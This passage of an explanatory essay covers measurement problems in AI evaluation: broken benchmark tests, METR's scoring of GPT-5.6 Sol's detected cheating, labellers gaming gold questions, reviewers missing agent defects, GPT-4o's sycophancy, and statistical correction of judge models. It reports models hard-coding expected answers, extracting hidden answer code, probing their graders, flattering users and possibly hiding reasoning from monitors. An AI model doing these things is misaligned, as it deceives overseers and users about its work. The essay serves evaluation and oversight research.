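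The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more flawed problems among those OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. METR's maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the grader, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because the changes METR sampled may have been wrong even where the tests were flawed, and 27 issues are too few to settle the matter.

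Unfair tests also change what a high score measures. An agent cannot deduce a function name it hasn't been given, but it may remember the name if the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes. The tests required this parameter even though the task description did not. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least one task.

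OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, while a review by software engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, task descriptions that were incomplete or misleading, and tests so weak that unfinished solutions could pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, so the cheaper review missed more of the faults that inflate scores.

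The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the original solution or writing incorrect code that a weak test accepted, none of which the benchmark's users wanted to measure.

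Strict tests lower the average score and weak tests raise it, so the two faults can partly cancel in the average, but both reduce the margin 1 − q − m. A benchmark with both faults may therefore give a plausible overall score and still distinguish poorly between two models. In training, it provides a weaker signal in favor of correct work.

Tests that reject correct work can also encourage hacking. *EvilGenie* included nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are a small sample, but on the 145 sound problems none of the three did this more than about 2% of the time. When an honest solution scores zero, any exploit with some chance of success has a higher expected reward, and training will reinforce it if it works. Removing tasks with faulty tests is probably less work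 than detecting every exploit.

An agent may also try to learn about the grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

### One model with three scores

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) had to decide this in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On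 one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count the attempt as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count the attempt as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one long task. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the task is longer than the model's 50% horizon. If she discards the four attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the task is at the horizon. If she counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the task is shorter than the horizon.

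METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense because the model did not do the task as set, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated avoids guessing how they would otherwise have ended. But this is fair only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and could not have solved. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

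Counting cheating as success gives the score a principal would record if she saw only whether the tests passed. It measures how often the model can pass the tests by any means. This may interest someone studying security, but it is a poor guide to how much work the model can do without cheating.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

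All three rules count undetected cheating as success, so the more than twentyfold difference between the lowest and highest figures reflects only the cheating that METR detected. If the model had hidden all its cheating, the three figures would have been identical and METR would have had no reason to doubt them.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. For the same reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. If training punished suspicious reasoning, the model could increase its reward by leaving that reasoning out and still cheating.

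## People who label and review AI output

Automatic tests can't determine which of two stories is better written or whether a summary is helpful, so AI developers ask people. They use the answers to train and compare models, and nobody rechecks most of the answers. The principal here is the firm that buys the answers, and the agent is the person who gives them. The firm can see how fast each person works. It can also mix in gold questions, whose answers it already knows, and count each person's errors on them.

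### Labelling for OpenAI at 5,000 answers an hour

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, describes on its website an early pipeline of this kind that OpenAI used in its work on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The model wrote several continuations of a text, and a labeller picked, for example, the most descriptive one. OpenAI trained the model on these choices, and the new version wrote the next batch. To finish an experiment within days, OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes.

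Scale normally sent each task to several people and held back finished batches while it gathered evidence about who had done them well. The deadline left no time for either precaution, so Scale sent one person's answer straight to OpenAI. Many tasks also had no clear right answer, which made it hard to tell honest labellers from people clicking at random.

Scale therefore relied on gold questions. To create them, it gave a small part of each project to several of its most trusted labellers and kept the tasks on which almost all of them agreed. It then hid these among the tasks for its wider workforce and accepted work only from people who answered enough of them correctly. Anyone whose quality seemed to slip received more gold questions. Scale also set alerts for unusual changes in throughput, average time per task and how often labellers agreed.

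In the project on descriptive writing, the right answer was very often the longest of the four options. A labeller who always picked the longest option could meet Scale's quality threshold and earn far more than one who read them all. Scale found the problem when an audit showed a dip in quality and the average time per task began to fall. It then added gold questions on which the longest option was wrong. Without that correction, OpenAI would have been partly training its model to write longer text.

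### What gold questions can show

If a worker must answer at least 80% of the gold questions correctly, the chance of passing depends on the worker's accuracy and the number of questions.

| | 8 of 10 needed | 32 of 40 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who is right 90% of the time | 93% | 98% |
| Worker who is right 60% of the time | 17% | 0.6% |

With ten questions, the firm wrongly rejects 7% of the good workers and admits about one in six of the poor ones. If it starts with equal numbers of each, about 15% of those who pass are poor workers. With forty questions, both mistakes become rare.

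*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels would get 10 gold questions and one who provides 1,600 would get 40, so workers who label more need fewer gold questions per label.

Rejecting workers after they have finished is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) disregarded 23 of its 41 paid crowdworkers, mainly for inattention and poor answers. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33, more than the $68.75 it paid local students.

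The figures in the table assume that gold questions are as difficult as the rest of the work. Scale's were easier, because tasks that trusted labellers agree on tend to be clear. Scale accepted this because it mainly wanted to remove malicious and unqualified workers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also recommends questions with highly certain answers. But *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did much better than poor ones on harder tasks and barely better on easy ones. Easy gold questions will therefore catch workers who click at random, but probably not those who skim the difficult cases.

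The firm also has to choose gold questions that workers can't pass by using shortcuts. If the longest option has an 85% chance of being right on each gold question, a worker who always picks it passes the ten-question test 82% of the time. If the firm instead selects ten questions where the longest option is right on exactly five, the same worker always scores 5 and fails. The firm can only do this for shortcuts it has thought of.

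### Workers who recognise the gold questions

A worker who can recognise the gold questions can pass even if the rest of their work is bad. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can work together to identify gold questions and give them extra attention. This is easier when the pool of gold questions is small, because the same ones keep coming back.

The problem is worse if each ordinary task goes to only one person, as in Scale's project for OpenAI. Any task that two workers have seen is then probably a check. Suppose a firm has 100 gold questions and shows each worker ten at random. If twenty workers compare lists, about 61 of the 100 questions will appear on more than one list.

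The firm can enlarge the pool of check tasks, for example by using a program to alter tasks with known answers. It can also send some ordinary tasks to two people, so that workers can't assume a repeated task is a check. A random audit of finished work, like the fundraising firm's callbacks, gives workers nothing to recognise in advance, but someone has to work out the right answer for each audited task.

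### Time spent on a task

Very short review times are a warning sign, since nobody can read a page in two seconds. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people graded the same AI answers, and their scores differed by more than two points in about 8% of cases. Many of these disagreements came from graders who gave several answers the same score very quickly, or who took more than 1,000 seconds and perhaps lost concentration.

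Between these extremes, time is a much weaker signal. In an image-labelling experiment reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), longer times were associated with higher accuracy on average, and bonus pay raised the time per image by 27%. But labellers got faster with practice and tended to become more accurate, so a drop in time can be a sign of growing skill.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check AI-generated labels that contained deliberate errors. In one analysis, time was uncorrelated with accuracy, but when the researchers divided people into four groups by time, the slower groups were more accurate and corrected more errors. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong labels (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time three people took to label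 a tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. They took nearly the same time on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where all three disagreed. Three people are a small sample, and they could all agree on a wrong label.

A fixed minimum time can also exclude good workers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people compare pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The study kept one unusually fast judge, a professional reader with a steady pace, after checking that this person's answers did not distort the results.

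A sudden change in pace is probably more informative than a comparison between people, and such a change supported Scale's suspicions. But anyone who knows about a minimum time can meet it by leaving the page open.

### Workers who submit AI answers

A worker can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit whatever it returns. Estimates of how many workers do this are old. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites one from 2023 that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. The share may be very different today, or for tasks that take only a click.

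Gold questions don't catch workers who submit AI answers if the AI gets those questions right. A worker who copies a model with a 2% error rate gets at least 8 of 10 right 99.9% of the time. Checking whether workers agree with one another may not help either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels for texts from 14 published studies. Language models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A firm that keeps the workers with the highest agreement could therefore favour those who submit AI answers over those who do the work themselves.

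If the firm only wants correct labels, this may not harm it much, though it could have bought the AI answers more cheaply itself. It matters more when the firm wants to know what people prefer or uses the labels to evaluate a model. In an evaluation, one model may be grading another that shares its mistakes, while the firm believes it has an independent human check.

### Why paying for accuracy buys less checking

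Many firms now give labellers an AI suggestion openly and ask them to correct it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse what this does to the incentive to check. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker catches and corrects an error with probability q. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it, so accuracy is

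1 − p(1 − q).

If p = 0.2, raising q from 0 to 0.8 raises accuracy from 80% to 96%, a gain of 16 percentage points. If p = 0.02, the same change in q raises accuracy from 98% to 99.6%, a gain of 1.6 points. A worker paid for accuracy therefore gains a tenth as much from checking, for the same effort.

A simple version used by Yin and colleagues makes the cost concrete. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, catches errors with probability q = e, and bears a burden of e²/2 per task. If the firm pays R for each correct answer, the worker maximises

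R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2,

which gives e = Rp. To get e = 0.8, the firm must pay R = 4 when p = 0.2 and R = 40 when p = 0.02, even though the worker's burden is 0.32 per task in both cases. The firm pays mostly for answers the AI had already got right. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. They prove that under any such linear scheme, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

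The result depends on the worker never paying a fine. A charge of 40 per wrong answer would create the same incentive, and at e = 0.8 and p = 0.02 it would cost the worker only 0.16 per task on average. But the charge would be difficult to collect, as with the fines for rarely discovered errors.

Yin and colleagues extend the result to every payment rule based on accuracy, but their lower bound rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. Their proof also assumes that the payment rule stays fixed as the AI improves, and a firm that adjusts the rule can pay less. In the same simple model with p = 0.02, a bonus of about 49 for every batch of 50 flawless answers also induces an effort of 0.8, and costs about 0.80 per task instead of 40. But the firm would have to know whether all 50 answers were right, and a worker who made the intended effort would still lose the bonus on 18% of batches.

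### Paying workers to catch planted mistakes

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which the firm shows the worker a suggestion it knows is wrong and pays a bonus B if the worker corrects it. If the firm does this with probability ρ, the worker in the simple model chooses e = ρB, which doesn't depend on p.

| Average pay per task for an effort of 0.8 | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
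|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct answer | 3.84 | 39.84 |
| Bonus of 16 on 5% sentinel tasks | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Bonus cost per real error avoided | 4 | 40 |

In the last row, sentinel tasks still keep workers checking at a constant price, but the workers find fewer errors as the AI improves. If an error does harm of 10, checking is worth paying for at p = 0.2 but not at p = 0.02. Sentinel tasks are useful with a very accurate AI only if its rare errors do a lot of harm.

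The firm can create a sentinel by altering a correct suggestion, or it can reuse a real mistake that someone corrected in the past. Altered suggestions may look unnatural, whereas a worker can usually recognise a past mistake only by checking the suggestion, so Yin and colleagues prefer past mistakes when they are available. However, these include only mistakes that somebody caught, so a firm that reuses them rewards workers for finding the kinds of error they already find.

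If workers can't perfectly distinguish sentinels from ordinary tasks, their effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If they can identify sentinels before making any effort, they don't check the ordinary tasks at all.

The model also assumes that workers know the bonus and the sentinel rate, respond rationally, and never change a right answer to a wrong one. The last assumption matters most in yes-or-no tasks, where a worker could reverse every suggestion without reading anything, collect the bonus on every sentinel, and make all the AI's right answers wrong. The firm can prevent this by including gold questions with correct suggestions and withholding bonuses from workers who change them.

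Yin and colleagues report that the method reduced the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The workers were simulated and followed the model's assumptions. The method still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers made only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort, but the study did not test how real labellers respond.

### People who review an agent's code

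A person reviewing an agent's work is in much the same position as a labeller who sees an AI suggestion. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a defect that the tests did not catch in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

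Participants readily noticed the faults that made a test fail, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 usable cases. The researchers traced how far each review got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
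| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.) In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. The largest loss came from people who checked without looking for anything specific.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left it in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, but their confidence did not become more accurate.

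Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how well a manager could identify careless reviews by their length. Successful reviews also had longer stretches without typing, probably because people were reading and thinking. Software that measures diligence by keystrokes could therefore give better reviewers lower scores.

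The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than they would usually have at work, but some said they would have checked more if the stakes had been real.

Experienced developers also rely on tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Relying on tests this way saves a lot of time but misses the kind of defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

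### Faster reviews with the same mistakes

Better tools for reviewers might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and records its steps. In the first study, participants asked the agent what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it guessed, and only half of the participants involved noticed.

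The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The third study tested a new interface built around the list, with each item linked to the evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 seconds in the old interface. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% before, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 in the old interface.

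With so few people, the new interface may have improved accuracy by more than this or not at all. But a firm that judged the interface by review speed and reviewer confidence would see clear improvements in both and might give each reviewer more work.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

To test directly whether reviewers catch errors, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose inserting known errors, which they call canaries, into agents' output. If a reviewer misses them, the employer can order a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They have not tested these proposals.

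Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a firm plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30 of them, along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the reviewers caught 60% of those too, so there were about 20 and 8 remain. If real errors are harder to catch and reviewers find only 30% of them, there were about 40 and 28 remain. The firm can't tell from the reviewers' results which case it is in, so it has to choose planted errors carefully. Errors that surfaced long after a review, or that an audit found, are better models than those reviewers usually catch.

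The firm needs to record every planted error so that it can remove the ones reviewers miss before anyone uses the work. It also needs to plant errors regularly, because their effect on attention may be brief. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is weak evidence for how often to plant errors.

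Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Such reuse would also give reviewers a reason to look for errors that seem planted. They also warn that if a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. A developer can reduce this risk by giving less weight to approvals from reviewers who have recently missed planted errors.

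## Automatic graders and user ratings corrected by a small audited sample

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of the proxy signals that OpenAI checked before the release had been favourable.

### The GPT-4o update

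OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on several signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the paper describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

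Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it.

Some expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's deployment process had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

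In a two-signal design, usage would count as throughput and a thumbs-down as a visible error. Flattery is worse than an ordinary hidden error because the person who receives it may press thumbs-up. Suppose 100 people each describe a bad business plan to the model. If 40 would approve of honest criticism and 60 would approve of encouragement, misleading encouragement raises the average rating, and giving ratings more weight produces more of it.

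The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had been used as a reward in training.

The testers seem to have been right to worry. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their worry. It would still have been a good reason to have experts grade a few hundred conversations for flattery before the launch.

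After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the A/B test looked good, and to giving spot checks more weight. It also planned an opt-in early test to gather user feedback. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction may catch flattery that users tire of, but probably not flattery they keep enjoying.

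### How a judge model grades

Experts can grade a few hundred conversations but not millions, so developers often use a language model, called a judge model, to grade another model's output. The developer gives the judge an output and instructions, such as a list of criteria, and the judge returns a verdict.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common forms of grading by a language model. In the first, the judge is given a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairings grows from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. In the second, the judge scores one answer at a time. This requires fewer verdicts but may miss small differences between answers, and the scores are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge.

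Judges make systematic errors as well as random ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, bias towards an answer because of its position, and bias due to what the judge knows. A developer can look for position bias by swapping the order of the two answers and asking the judge again. Gaps in the judge's knowledge are harder to find, because the judge will make the same mistake in either order.

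### How well judges agree with people

A simple agreement rate can be misleading. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and detects nothing. Two other numbers are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Statisticians combine them in Youden's J:

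J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

This is the same margin as for software tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Two judge models graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
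|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large's grades for Gemma 3's biology answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance, but it was much better at grading the other model's. Stronger judges would presumably do better, but a developer can't assume that a judge that worked well on one model or subject will work well on the next.

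Other evidence is harder to interpret because it is not always clear what the judge's scores are being compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on grading coding agents' work, had expert scores for only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the paper's agreement figures mostly compare one model with another. The judges and agents also came from a single model family.

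*EuroExec* (2026) recommends human evaluation for business decisions and reports that the one leading model it tried as a judge showed the biases other researchers had described. But it acknowledges that another panel of experts would have produced different numbers, and that adding new models becomes infeasible once the original experts are no longer available.

### When the judge also trains the model

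Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes. After such training, a rising score from the same judge may reflect a closer fit to its verdicts rather than better work.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and half of a model's outputs are good. The judge then passes 60% of them. After training against this judge, the pass rate rises to 75%. This could mean that the model has improved, so that 75% of its outputs are good and the judge's error rates haven't changed. It could also mean that half the outputs are still bad but the judge now passes 60% of the bad ones, because training has favoured outputs with flaws this judge misses.

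Most real cases probably fall in between. If the judge grades longer answers higher, the model will learn to write longer ones, as GPT-2 nearly did in OpenAI's early labelling project. The developer needs some grades from another source to find out how much of the gain is real, because she can't find out by using the same judge again.

### Correcting the judge's score

Experts don't have to regrade everything to provide this. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors set out the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which shows how to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are. For a judge model, the estimate is

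corrected rate = judge's pass rate over all outputs + average of (expert grade − judge grade) over the audited sample,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Random audits can also deter cheating, as they did among the fundraisers, but here the developer uses them only to measure.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. The developer draws 200 outputs at random and has experts grade them.

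| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 126 | 34 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The judge passed 34 outputs that the experts failed and failed 4 that the experts passed, so the average difference is (4 − 34)/200, or −15 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 80% − 15 points = 65%. The judge and experts agree on 162 of the 200 outputs, or 81%, even though the judge overstates the pass rate by 15 points.

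The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, comes from two sources. The judge's pass rate covers only 10,000 outputs, and the correction covers only 200:

SE² = Var(judge)/10,000 + Var(expert − judge)/200 = 0.16/10,000 + 0.1675/200.

This gives a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If the developer ignored the judge and used only the 200 expert grades, her estimate would again be 65%, but with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or about 3.4 points. Without the judge, she would need about 267 expert grades to reach 2.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce the standard error about as much as 67 more expert grades would.

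### Why the gain is modest

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 audits. If the judge graded a million outputs instead of 10,000, the standard error would fall only from 2.92 to 2.89 points. A judge that disagreed with experts less often would help more. If it wrongly passed 4% of all outputs and wrongly failed 1%, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 850 audits.

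A bad judge can make the estimate worse than the audits alone. If the judge passed outputs by tossing a coin, the formula would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 4.9 points. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when audits cover a small share of the outputs, adding the judge improves the estimate only if the variance of its grades is less than twice their covariance with the expert grades. For pass/fail grades, this means experts must pass the outputs the judge approved more than 50 percentage points more often than those it rejected. In the example, they pass 79% of the first group and 10% of the second, a difference of 69 points.

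A refinement called PPI++ removes this danger, at least in large samples. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.8 points.

The weight matters more when the random sample happens to be unrepresentative. Suppose the judge had passed 170 of the 200 audited outputs instead of 160, and experts had therefore passed 137. The pass rate estimated from the audits alone would be 68.5%, which is too high because the sample contained too many outputs of the kind experts usually pass. The original formula gives 80% + (68.5% − 85%) = 63.5%, which overcorrects. With a weight of 0.69, the estimate is 68.5% + 0.69 × (80% − 85%), or about 65%.

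### Choosing which outputs to audit

With a fixed budget, the developer also has to decide how many outputs to audit and which ones. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best audit rate when every output has the same chance of selection:

p = √( (c_judge/c_expert) × D/(V − D) ),

where c_judge and c_expert are the costs of one grade from each, V is the variance of the expert grades and D is the average squared difference between the two grades. For pass/fail grades, D is just the share of outputs on which they disagree.

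In the example, D = 0.19 and V = 0.2275. If an expert grade costs a thousand times as much as a judge's, the best audit rate is about 7%. With the better judge, which disagrees on only 5% of outputs, it is under 2%. The best audit rate rises as D approaches V, and once D exceeds V, the developer should drop the judge and pay experts to grade everything. In this example, that happens at a disagreement rate of just under 23%, so a judge that agrees with experts 77% of the time would be useless for this purpose.

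The developer can do better by auditing more where the judge is more likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the audit rate for each kind of output should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. When that error is above a certain limit, experts should grade every output of that kind.

Suppose half of the 10,000 outputs are short and half are long, and the judge wrongly passes 4% of all the short ones and 36% of all the long ones. The square roots of these rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so long outputs should have three times the audit rate of short ones. A total of 200 audits would then cover 50 short outputs (1%) and 150 long ones (3%).

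The sample now contains too many long outputs, so the developer has to reweight it. Each audited short output stands for 100 outputs and each long one for about 33. If auditors find 2 wrong passes among the short outputs and 54 among the long ones, the raw rate is 56/200 = 28%. The reweighted rate is (2 × 100 + 54 × 33.3)/10,000 = 20%, which is correct. This estimate is about as precise as one from 250 audits spread evenly.

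The gain depends on knowing in advance where the judge makes mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive their rules as if the developer knew this, but acknowledge that in practice she has to estimate it, which is difficult before any audits. A bad estimate wastes some of the audit budget but doesn't bias the result, provided every output has some chance of being audited and she reweights the audited outputs by the probabilities she actually used to select them.

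Selecting outputs to catch errors is a different task. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, which stops a model's answer when a cheap safety score falls below a calibrated threshold. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%, it caught about 80% of the wrong maths solutions from one model but only 32% of the harmful conversations in another data set. Its developers suggest using such a score to decide when to call in more expensive checkers.

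Auditing only the outputs a monitor flags may be a good way to stop bad outputs, but developers can't use those audits to estimate how many bad outputs remain. Outputs with good scores are never audited, so reweighting the audited sample can't account for them. A developer who wants to do both could audit everything the monitor flags and a random 1% of the rest.

### Comparing two models

A developer deciding whether to release a new version usually cares about the difference between its pass rate and the current version's. If she audits 200 outputs from each version and each corrected rate has a standard error of 2.9 points, the difference has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so an apparent improvement of 5 points could easily be chance.

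She may be tempted to save money by measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct the score of the other. The usual formula for this is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical researchers devised for imperfect screening tests:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/J.

In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The correction made the result worse because it divides by J, so a low J magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models. PPI++ with separate audits for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

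Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates also failed in maths, where the warning signs were weaker. The two models were almost tied, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction scored Gemma 3 significantly lower with both judges. PPI++ with a separate audit for each model gave an estimate close to the true difference.

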